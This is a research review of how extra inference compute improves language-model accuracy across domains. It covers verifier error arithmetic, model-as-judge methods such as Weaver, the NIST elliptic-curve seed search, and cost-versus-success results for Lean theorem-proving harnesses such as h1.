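In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, by how often Llama 3.1 70B solved them in 20 attempts. They then used 15 to 20 times as much compute per question on methods such as voting and debate between copies of the model. Their figures can be converted into odds.

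| Questions | One attempt | 15–20 times the compute | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (solved over 75% of the time) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Medium (25–75%) | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Hard (under 25%) | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 | 2.3 |

The easy questions gained about a quarter as much as the medium ones in percentage points, but slightly more in odds. The hard group is difficult to interpret because most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so blind guessing would score about 10%. Some questions are also classed as hard because of bad luck in the 20 attempts. If the baseline comes from those same attempts, a fresh set of attempts would score a little higher even without extra compute.

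Within a subject, the benefit of longer answers depends on the model as well as on difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the shorter and longer answers of eight open models on the AIME and GPQA Diamond. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of its short answers and 45% of its long ones, whereas DeepSeek R1 was right in 61% of its short answers and 48% of its long ones. On easy problems, all eight models were more accurate in their shorter answers.

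These differences don't directly measure the effect of compute, because Agarwal and colleagues sorted answers by the length the models happened to write, and models tend to write more when they are struggling. The researchers used only problems with both short and long answers, which removes part of this bias. The contrast between Qwen3-32B and R1 is still informative, because both were tested on the same pool of problems. The researchers suggest that training explains the contrast, because some reinforcement learning methods favour short answers and produce models that can't reason coherently at length.

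Truong and colleagues collected up to 2,500 answers from each of 12 models to each of 120 questions. With item response theory, they could use a model's results on the easier half of a benchmark to predict how its success on the harder half would grow with more attempts. They could also use results on the 2024 AIME to predict this growth on the 2025 AIME. Within one kind of task, then, differences in difficulty can account for much of the difference in how success grows with more attempts.

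The researchers left out questions that models almost never solved. They applied a model's ability on one benchmark to another only when both measured the same skill, so they didn't test whether results in mathematics predict the gains in a subject like law. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts benchmarks from different subjects on a common scale and gives each its own difficulty and steepness, but it uses that scale to compare different models, not the same model at different inference budgets.

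### Which differences survive a fair comparison?

A fair comparison would use the same model and harness in each domain, with tasks that the model solves about equally often at the starting budget, for example between 30% and 70% of the time. Researchers would select the tasks using one set of runs and measure the baseline using a second, so that bad luck in the first set doesn't look like a later improvement. They would multiply the compute by the same factor in every domain, give the same feedback, and report the odds of success corrected for guessing. None of the studies above does all of this.

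Sun and colleagues come fairly close for contest mathematics and science. They gave each model ten attempts at each of the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME and four at each of the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The table compares low effort with the highest effort tested. Only the GPQA odds include the correction for guessing, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a guess is very unlikely to be right.

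| Model | AIME 2026 | Odds multiplied by | GPQA Diamond | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3% → 97.3% | 13.8 | 78.8% → 90.0% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 11.3 | 91.0% → 93.1% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 9.4 | 81.8% → 90.0% | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 5.1 | 84.2% → 94.3% | 3.2 |
| Inkling | 77.7% → 94.3% | 4.7 | 65.3% → 87.9% | 4.5 |
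| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7% → 97.0% | 3.7 | 86.1% → 89.8% | 1.4 |

The odds of a correct answer rose more on the AIME than on GPQA for all six models, often by several times as much, and most of them had similar starting scores on the two tests. Sol gained only 3.0 points on the AIME and 2.1 on GPQA, but its odds on the AIME rose 11-fold. That increase is very uncertain because it comes from a drop from ten wrong answers to one in 300 attempts. Inkling gained more points on GPQA, but its odds rose about equally on both tests. Of the other two models, GLM-5.2 has no low setting, and DeepSeek V4 Flash started so high that its scores moved by no more than a point between low and high effort.

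Faulty answer keys probably can't explain the gap. If 5% of the GPQA answer key were wrong, Claude Sonnet 5's multiplier would rise from 2.6 to 3.9, still far below 13.8. A more serious problem is that the same effort setting can increase compute by different amounts on different tests. On tasks that each model solved at every setting, the highest effort used up to 42 times as much compute as the lowest, but the increase varied widely. Compute may have increased more on the AIME than on GPQA, so the size of the gap is uncertain even though its direction is consistent.

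The unequal increases also make it hard to rank software against either of them. Across the seven models with a low setting, the median increase in the odds was only about 1.5-fold on both Terminal-Bench and the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. But Sol's costs on tasks it always solved rose just 2.5-fold on Terminal-Bench and 4.5-fold on SWE-Bench Pro. Terminal-Bench also had time limits, and any SWE-Bench Pro solution that cost more than $5 counted as a failure, which penalised high effort in particular.

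Difficulty doesn't easily explain the weak gains outside mathematics and logic in the earlier studies that Sprague and colleagues collected. The average score on those tasks started at 56% and rose by less than a point. With a starting score so close to the middle of the scale, even a modest sensitivity to compute should produce a visible gain. The average could come from a mix of very easy and very hard questions, but that would have to be true across a large and varied collection of tasks.

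The same argument applies to HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues recorded a median score of 0.38, so the benchmark was neither saturated nor out of reach. If the odds had risen 1.6-fold for each tenfold increase in tokens, as on FrontierMath, the 625-fold increase would have raised the score from 0.38 to about 0.70. This is only a rough guide, because a score against a doctor's checklist isn't a probability of success. But the measured gain was only 0.3 percentage points. Either extra compute does little for medical advice, or the improvement didn't show because the judge was noisy and most attempts ended early.

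## Why does it matter whether an answer can be checked?

Making more attempts at a problem helps only if someone can tell which attempt is right. With a reliable check, even a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries can be useful, because the check removes the failures. If the only judge is a model that sometimes accepts wrong answers, the benefit of more attempts stops growing at a level set by the judge's errors. Whether answers can be checked explains some differences between domains that difficulty doesn't, including part of why gains in medicine are weak. It explains much less when the model lacks information, the work is simply long, or none of the attempts is right.

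### The arithmetic of checking

If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being right, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one right answer, and 500 attempts have a 99% chance. A perfect verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, so it will find a right answer whenever the attempts include one.

Now suppose that the verifier also accepts 5% of wrong answers. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts on average one right answer and about five wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are right. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts about ten right answers and fifty wrong ones, which is still 17%. If p is the chance that an attempt is right and f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

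p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
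| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

Harder problems therefore need better verifiers. A verifier with a 5% error rate works well when half of the attempts are right, but it is nearly useless when only one in a thousand is right.

Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but misses half of the right ones, the model needs twice as many attempts. A vote among the accepted answers can also do better than the formula predicts if the right answers agree with each other and the wrong ones differ, but voting fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

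### A search with a perfect check

Few real problems outside mathematics have a perfect verifier, but one did in October 2026. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST had published a set of elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects used for digital signatures. Each curve was derived from a number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. According to a rumour, they were scrambled English sentences. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a reward to anyone who could find the sentences.

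*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's model Claude without mentioning the rumour. The model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock. Starting the generator with 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and taking the 1,842nd block of 20 bytes gives the seed of the curve P-256.

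Anyone can confirm this answer by running the generator and comparing the result with the published seed. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, did so with his own program. A seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong recipe has practically no chance of matching it by accident. The check also takes so little compute that a computer can try each of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years as a starting time. It is still unclear why the recipe produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, but this doesn't weaken the match.

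### Wrong answers that pass the test

Software tests are a less reliable check because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models repeatedly attempt tasks from two sets of simple programming problems until a solution passed the original tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

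The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted solutions were wrong. For some of the weaker models, accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have matched GPT-4o's accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that this is because weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code. The formula above predicts a similar result without that assumption, because a lower p means that a larger share of accepted answers are wrong.

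Accepted answers also became less reliable as the number of attempts grew. The formula still holds for each problem, but across a set of problems, the model solves the easy ones within a few attempts. Later attempts therefore go to hard problems, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. The invented example below has 100 problems. Each attempt has a 50% chance of being right on half of them and a 1% chance on the other half. The verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, and the model stops at the first accepted answer.

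| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers | Wrong answers accepted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 11.3 | 35.7 |
| 20 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 21.8 |
| Unlimited | 56.0 | 44.0 | 12.0 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the best limit here is four attempts, even if computation is free. On a benchmark that counts only right answers, the score would keep rising with more attempts. In the programming experiments, when an undetected bug did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. If the harm is great enough, it is best not to use the model at all.

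These models are now old, and both sets of tasks are easy for current models. The experiments also used tests written by people, whereas a model working on new software often has to write its own. But the limit applies to any method that resamples until an imperfect verifier accepts an answer, regardless of the model's age.

### Models as judges

Most questions have neither a proof checker nor a test suite, so the judge is usually another model, or the same one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a formal definition of how much a model can gain from judging its own answers. Let J(f) be the average score of the answers that model f produces, and let J(f | g) be the average score after a verifier g has filtered or reweighted those answers. The generation–verification gap is then

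gap(f, g) = J(f | g) − J(f).

When f and g are the same model, this gap is how much the model gains by checking its own answers. In the earlier example, filtering raised the share of right answers from 1% to 17%, a gap of 16 points. A model that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one point, so Song and colleagues also defined a relative gap. For each question, they divided the gain by the difference between a perfect score and the original one, then averaged over the questions.

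One study sampled 128 answers per question from models of several sizes, all released by 2024, and had models grade the answers. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from checking themselves with nearly any method, although they did get some questions right. For larger models, the relative gain from checking grew with the compute used in pretraining (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text), but only for some ways of checking, such as having the model reason about an answer and then score it. The absolute gain showed no such trend.

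A check that is easy in principle may be too hard for the model. Computer scientists believe that large sudoku puzzles are much harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. Song and colleagues tested models on small four-by-four puzzles, and only the largest models gained by checking their own solutions. Qwen-2 72B's score rose from 9% to 26%, while smaller models in the same family gained almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the smaller models' training data included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus.

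Combining several verifiers can make up for the weaknesses of each. If two verifiers each accept 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of wrong answers get past both. In the example with a 1% success rate, this raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 80%. But in practice, models tend to miss the same mistakes, and some are much worse verifiers than others.

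*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that uses many models to judge answers and gives more weight to the more reliable judges. Weaver estimates reliability mainly from how often the judges agree with one another, so it needs the correct answers to only about 1% of the questions. In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and up to 33 other models judged them. The questions came from a mathematics benchmark and three multiple-choice exams, including GPQA Diamond.

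| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average score from ten leading judges | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Best single judge on a standard ranking | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

A perfect verifier would have raised accuracy by 23.5 points over using the first answer. Majority voting achieved 16% of that gain, and Weaver achieved 82%. Much of the apparent limit on repeated attempts can therefore come from the difficulty of choosing between them. Weaver achieved a similar share of the possible gain on GPQA's science questions (77%) and on mathematics (75%), although judging is easier on GPQA because each question has only four possible answers.

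Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the remaining shortfall, here 4.2 points, the generation–verification gap. Song and colleagues define the term in almost the opposite way, so that a large gap means checking works well. Weaver did worse on a set of olympiad problems where right answers were rare, as the formula would predict. It also added a lot of computation, though a small model trained to imitate its scores kept about 98% of its accuracy with a tiny fraction of that computation.

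*FUSE* (2026) extended the method to combine judges without any known answers. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) compared four ways to combine judges and found Weaver the most accurate on 18 of 26 layout tasks.

### Three kinds of gap

People can often recognise something that they couldn't have produced, but the reasons vary. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of generation–verification gap:

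- A computational gap exists when a solution is harder to find than to check, as with a large sudoku.
- A factual gap exists when a model can recognise a fact that it can't recall, much as a person may pick out a name from a list without being able to remember it unprompted.
- An aesthetic gap exists when a model can tell good work from bad but can't produce the good work itself. It is hard to measure because people disagree about what is good.

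Extra computation most obviously helps when a model has to work out an answer that can be checked, because it can keep searching until an answer passes. It is less clear how extra computation would help when the model is missing a fact.

Davidson and colleagues studied how factual gaps arise by teaching models 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models from four families on ten differently worded statements of each fact. After each pass through the statements, they asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. The training data contained no such questions.

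All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. At some points in training, a model judged the statements far better than chance but could produce almost none of the answers. The gap usually closed with more training, though it never did for the smallest Phi-4 model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

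A similar gap appears in commercial models for facts that few web pages mention. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve the ability to give or check answers, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

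This kind of recognition helps someone who already has a candidate answer, but it can't replace recall. Suppose GPT-5.4 checked 1,000 possible scores for one game and accepted 12% of the incorrect ones. It would accept about 120 wrong scores, and probably the right one too, and would have no way to tell which was right.

Judging its own guesses may not help a model either. On a set of trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point for models that answered 14% to 41% of the questions correctly. This is likely because the models were judging wrong answers that they already rated as plausible, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves.

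### What checking explains

If checking matters, a model that can't check its own work should gain the most from being told whether it is right. The results of McFadyen and colleagues fit this. Such feedback helped far more on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, than on FrontierMath, where they could test their work by running code.

Medicine provides a more direct test. *To aggregate or Not to Aggregate?*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studied aggregation, in which a model reads several of its own attempts and writes a new answer from them. The paper compares the average score of one attempt with the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, and measures how much of that gap aggregation closes. Aggregation closed 48% of the gap in structured reasoning, such as mathematical proofs, but only 21% in medical reasoning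 without tools.

The possible improvement was about the same size in both domains. The medical attempts included right answers often enough, but the model made poor use of them. A weak ability to check answers would produce this result, and differences in difficulty don't easily explain it. The paper's own explanation is that the medical attempts tended to be competing interpretations of a case, whereas proof attempts often contained partial progress that the model could combine.

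Aggregation worked best on questions that the model researched with tools, recovering 57%, although nothing like a proof checker is available for those questions. Different attempts found different pieces of evidence, and the model could combine them. So extra attempts can also help by supplying parts of an answer, even when no single attempt is right.

Combining attempts without checking them can spread a mistake from a few answers to many. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a programming problem in which the model had to write a complete program without using tools, but a few of its answers tried to use them anyway. The model then repeatedly rewrote its answers after reading earlier ones. The mistake stayed rare with 8 answers per round but became much more common with 128. Scoring the answers and selecting among them before each round raised the final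 accuracy from 40% to 87%.

### What checking leaves out

Some questions depend on information the model doesn't have, such as a patient's test results or the score of a game absent from its training data, and no amount of checking can supply it. If there are only a few possible answers, the model can guess until a perfect verifier accepts one, but the information then comes from the verifier. Tools are a more practical remedy. They raised the models' scores on the medical questions in *To aggregate or Not to Aggregate?*, though aggregation still added little.

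Other tasks need a lot of computation because they are long. Adding up ten thousand numbers involves no search, but a model that works through them step by step needs more tokens for a longer list. Its score rises with the token budget only until it can finish. A perfect check at the end doesn't help a model that runs out of tokens halfway, as models with small budgets did in AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones. Checks along the way can help by catching mistakes early, but the model still has to do all the steps.

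Checking also can't help when every attempt is wrong. Snell and colleagues found that no search method made real progress on the hardest fifth of their mathematics problems. Reading failed attempts can even do harm. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a small model working on problems it could otherwise solve was less accurate after reading a set of wrong answers than when it started afresh. The paper tested only one round of aggregation, so several rounds might work better.

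The search for the origin of the curve seeds had the same problem before 2026. Valsorda published the seeds with the bounty, so for three years anyone could test an idea with complete certainty. But the bounty described the task as finding English sentences, and no sentence could have been right. The search succeeded only when Claude tried a different kind of answer.

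## Why do competition mathematics and formal proof gain so much?

Mathematics benefits from extra inference compute for two reasons. Calculations and proofs are often long chains in which each step depends on the last, and a model can only complete such a chain by writing many tokens. The answer also follows from the question, so a model that doesn't remember a result can often work it out. Formal proof adds an almost perfect check, which lets a program keep a model working on one problem for days. But on research-level problems, a tenfold increase in spending improves the odds of a proof by only about as much as it improves the odds of success in software.

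### Steps that have to come one after another

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, typically several dozen or more. The hardware does most of the work inside a layer in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. Wider layers therefore add computation per token without adding sequential steps.

Some problems need more sequential steps than that. One example is to start with the number 3 and repeat two steps a million times: square the number, then keep the remainder after dividing by some large number N. Nobody knows a substantially faster method that works without the factors of N, and using a million computers instead of one would save little time. A model with 100 layers has no known way to compute the answer in a single pass. But if it writes down each intermediate result, it can feed that result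 back into its first layer. Writing a thousand tokens allows up to a thousand times as many sequential steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a precise version of this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that suit highly parallel computation. If a standard but unproved assumption holds, it can't do even some simple jobs, such as tracking the state of a machine through a long list of instructions. A transformer that writes one intermediate token per instruction can do that job. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks including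 repeated squaring. Writing out the steps greatly raised accuracy, especially for models with few layers.

These theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right weights, but a trained model may still choose its steps badly. They also apply better to calculation than to discovery. The solution to an olympiad problem may fit on one page, while most of the tokens go to ideas that fail, and a model could try those ideas in parallel. Long programming tasks have dependent steps too, so the need to work in sequence can't fully explain why mathematics gains more than, say, science questions.

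### Work in place of memory

A well-posed mathematical problem contains almost everything needed to solve it. Suppose a model can't recall the formula for the sum of the first n cubes. It can compute the first few sums (1, 9, 36, 100), identify them as the squares of 1, 3, 6 and 10, extend the pattern to a general formula and prove it by induction. This takes a few hundred tokens, while recalling the formula would take one line. If the model can't recall the date of an obscure treaty, it can't derive the date this way, however many tokens it uses.

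Remembering known results still saves a model a great deal of work, and a model that has to derive them may use up its compute budget before it finishes. Researchers can measure this in formal proof by removing a model's access to a library of known theorems and counting how many problems it still solves.

### Lean and the h1 loop

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Mathlib, a shared library, supplies definitions and proved theorems. An author can fill a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", and Lean reports what remains to be proved at that point. For example, to prove that n + 0 = n, a model might split the claim into a base case and an inductive step, mark both with "sorry", read the two remaining goals, and prove them one at a time.

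Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, built a simple harness around this kind of feedback. It doesn't tell the model how to plan a proof or divide it into parts. It runs the following loop:

1. The model edits part of a proof file. It can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of code separately.
2. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns the errors and remaining goals. The model keeps editing, up to a set number of turns.
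3. The model submits the file, and a separate program called SafeVerify compares it with the original statement. SafeVerify rejects proofs with gaps, added assumptions or a changed statement.
4. After a rejection, another model call condenses the record into a summary of what has been proved, what failed and which library theorems were useful.
5. The model continues from the current file with this summary, until a proof passes or the money runs out.

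Among the longest runs that ended in a proof, one went through 1,123 rounds of reflection and another took 95 hours. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate contest, reflection raised the number solved by the cheap open model DeepSeek V4 Flash from 554 to 598, while the average cost per problem fell from $1.96 to $1.08.

The loop also has to stop the model from giving up. The instructions for the summary forbid any claim that a problem is impossible or too hard, because the model would treat such a claim as settled in the next round. On six open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, with the same $150 limit on every attempt.

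The library test shows how far work during inference can make up for what a model doesn't remember. Without search, the ability to test code fragments, and Lean's tools for inspecting definitions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 49 of 100 PutnamBench problems instead of 69. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 49 instead of 63 on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of doctoral qualifying exams. At the same budget, then, the models solved between a fifth and a third fewer problems than with the full set of tools. Adding back any one search tool, or the ability to test fragments, recovered most of the loss. The models evidently didn't need one particular source of knowledge, as long as they had some way to look things up or try them out.

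### What more spending buys

Moalla and colleagues measured compute in dollars at public prices, because an output token can cost a hundred times as much as a cached input token. The table gives results for 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled and that others had then written in Lean.

| Model | Spending per problem | Solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | under $0.30 | 50 |
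| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under $9 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 14 more problems with about 16 times the spending, or roughly 12 more per tenfold increase. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven more with six times the spending, or nine more per tenfold increase. Each tenfold increase multiplied the odds of success by 1.6 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, close to the earlier estimates from AISI's tests of 1.6 for FrontierMath and 1.7 for software. These are rough figures from single runs, and the DeepSeek curve may be too low because the researchers had switched off reflection by mistake. But there is no sign in them that formal proof has an unusually steep curve at this level.

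Using a newer model can help more than increasing the budget. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66 problems at about a third of the cost Gemini 3.1 Pro needed to solve that many, and eventually solved 78. An earlier Google DeepMind agent had solved 66 with a limit of $100 per problem.

On PutnamBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 problems in one attempt each, at an average cost of $9.17. About a year earlier, *HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) had solved 462 of 660, then the best result from a publicly available system. Scores rise steeply with average spending because only the problems still unsolved add further cost. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 69.5% to 89.0% as its average cost rose from $0.40 to $1.08.

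The end of such a curve can be expensive. Moalla and colleagues made eight further attempts at each of the last two problems. These would have cost an estimated $5,800 if the team had stopped them all at the first success, compared with about $6,200 for the whole first run on 672 problems. Seven attempts succeeded on one problem and one on the other. PutnamBench's maintainers had meanwhile corrected the statement of the problem solved seven times, so the extra compute may not be why it was solved.

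Published solutions to old contest problems may have helped, though a model still has to turn an ordinary solution into Lean. Newer problems are a fairer test. GPT-5.2 solved all 12 problems from the 2025 contest, which it predates, for $565. That included $82 for the problem on which an earlier system had needed a special workflow and a $1,000 budget.

Open problems are much harder. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 targets listed as open, and it settled eight. One concerns how long a sequence can be before every two-colouring must contain an evenly spaced run of one colour, and another concerns whether a highly entangled quantum state of nine particles exists. The failures on the other 228 don't show whether ten times the budget would have produced a proof.

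Some of the formal statements turned out to be wrong. The Lean version of one form of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of spaces, lacked a necessary condition, and h1 found a short disproof of that version. Two of the eight successes came only after the statement was repaired. Lean can check with near certainty that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement expresses the intended question.

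### One long attempt or several short ones

h1 can abandon one approach and start another within a single attempt, so the attempt's chance of success keeps rising with the budget. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, on five open Erdős problems, with both systems using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus is a simple loop like h1, while the full version also runs several provers in parallel and develops competing proof sketches.

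| Method | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full, one attempt | 76% | $317 |

These costs exclude searches that found nothing. In h1, where the full cost could be counted, one long attempt reached a success rate of 82.5% for $138 on average, while three attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. With still larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

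Repeated attempts work best when the time to a solution varies a lot between attempts. Moalla and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an attempt has an 80% chance of success after $1, a 10% chance of success after $100, and a 10% chance of failure after $100. One attempt succeeds 90% of the time and costs $20.80 on average. Two parallel attempts that both stop at the first proof succeed 99% of the time and cost $9.92 on average, because at least one usually succeeds after $1. A single long attempt works better when it can build on lemmas it has already proved, which a new attempt would have to prove again.

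Neither approach helped with a sixth problem, Erdős 125. All sixteen h1 attempts ended when Lean timed out, whereas the full AlphaProof Nexus solved the problem in half of its attempts. With ten attempts, h1's average over all six problems levelled off at 83.3%, or five out of six, because of the software around the model.

The gain from extra compute also depends on the harness. AxProverBase, another simple loop, writes a complete new proof after each round of feedback, while h1 changes only the part that needs fixing. With the same Gemini 3 Flash model and a $20 limit, AxProverBase wrote nearly ten times as many output tokens per problem as h1 but solved 18 of 100 problems, while h1 solved 69.

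Thinking longer before each edit can reduce the total cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the same 100 problems at low reasoning effort, at an average cost of $20.63, and 99 at high effort, at an average cost of $5.34. It needed far fewer rounds of trial and error at high effort. A limit on the length of each response could therefore make a model use more compute on the whole problem.

### Diminishing returns in smaller provers

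Before general models became good at Lean, most systems used smaller models trained specifically to write proofs. Their results show the effect of giving a prover with limited ability many more attempts. *OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-weight prover to revise failed proofs using Lean's error messages and similar proofs from a database. Its budget is the number of independent attempts multiplied by the maximum number of rounds in each.

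| Benchmark | Budget of 8 | Budget of 256 | Odds multiplied by, per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F (school contests) | 87.5% | 92.8% | 1.5 |
| ProverBench (mixed) | 51.3% | 56.9% | 1.2 |
| ProofNet (undergraduate textbooks) | 25.6% | 32.8% | 1.3 |
| MathOlympiadBench | 15.5% | 22.0% | 1.3 |
| PutnamBench | 6.4% | 11.3% | 1.5 |

Each doubling of the budget added less than the one before. On ProofNet, raising it from 8 to 16 added 2.1 points, while raising it from 128 to 256 added 0.9. The scores are also slightly inflated, because Ma and colleagues report the best split they found between rounds and attempts for each budget.

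The best split between rounds of revision and number of attempts depended on difficulty. On the four easier benchmarks, 16 rounds of revision usually worked best. On PutnamBench, 8 rounds and 32 attempts solved 11.3% of problems, while 16 rounds and 16 attempts solved 10.7%. The difference is about four problems, but it fits what we would expect when each attempt has a small chance of success, since halving the number of attempts then almost halves the number of successes.

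With 32 attempts, removing Lean's feedback lowered the PutnamBench score from 11.3% to 7.0%. This comparison overstates the value of the error messages, because the version without feedback also stopped after one round and so used less compute.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated attempts over a wider range, with the model starting each proof from scratch. The 32-billion-weight model solved 48 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. The first doubling added 11 problems and the last added 5. Each attempt averaged nearly 19,000 tokens, so 2,048 attempts used about 38 million tokens per problem.

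By comparison, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 of the problems in h1 at $1.08 each. At its listed price, that would buy fewer than four million output tokens, even with nothing spent on input. A shortage of tokens therefore does not fully explain the specialised model's failures. Much of the difficulty for such provers was writing Lean. Varambally and colleagues noted in 2025 that general models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench in ordinary mathematical language, while the best public provers solved 13% in Lean.

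Starting afresh can still be better than correcting a bad proof. Goedel-Prover-V2, an older prover of the same size, solved 86 problems with 184 attempts, each with up to three rounds of self-correction. Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 with 1,024 fresh attempts, which used about as much compute by one estimate of the work needed to attend to earlier text. With only 32 attempts, self-correction solved more problems, 57 to 48. Leang and colleagues suggest that later corrections often repeat a mistake from the first draft. The general models in h1 seem better at dropping a failed approach.

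Many attempts fail, so a system can save compute by recognising early which ones will. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to estimate whether another try was worthwhile, based on how similar the earlier failed proofs were and how varied their error messages were. On 85 PutnamBench problems, their agent matched the accuracy of one with a fixed number of tries while using 28.9% less compute.

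### Contests without a proof checker

In an ordinary contest, a model receives a problem in English and must produce an answer or a written proof. The best models are now close to a perfect score on the AIME, the contest on which OpenAI first showed o1's accuracy rising steeply with inference compute. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had little to gain from extra effort because it already solved nearly every problem at low effort. A limit on inference compute that would have removed most of o1's ability on the AIME would therefore barely affect Sol's. The steep gains now occur on harder problems.

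For weaker models, a formal check can still add a lot. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary reasoning with Lean. One model proposes an answer to the problem. A second writes a Lean statement that this answer is correct, a judge model compares the statement with the original question, and a prover tries to prove it. If the proof fails, the judge decides whether to repair the Lean code or send the problem back for new reasoning. The system can therefore largely check for itself answers that otherwise only the competition organisers could confirm.

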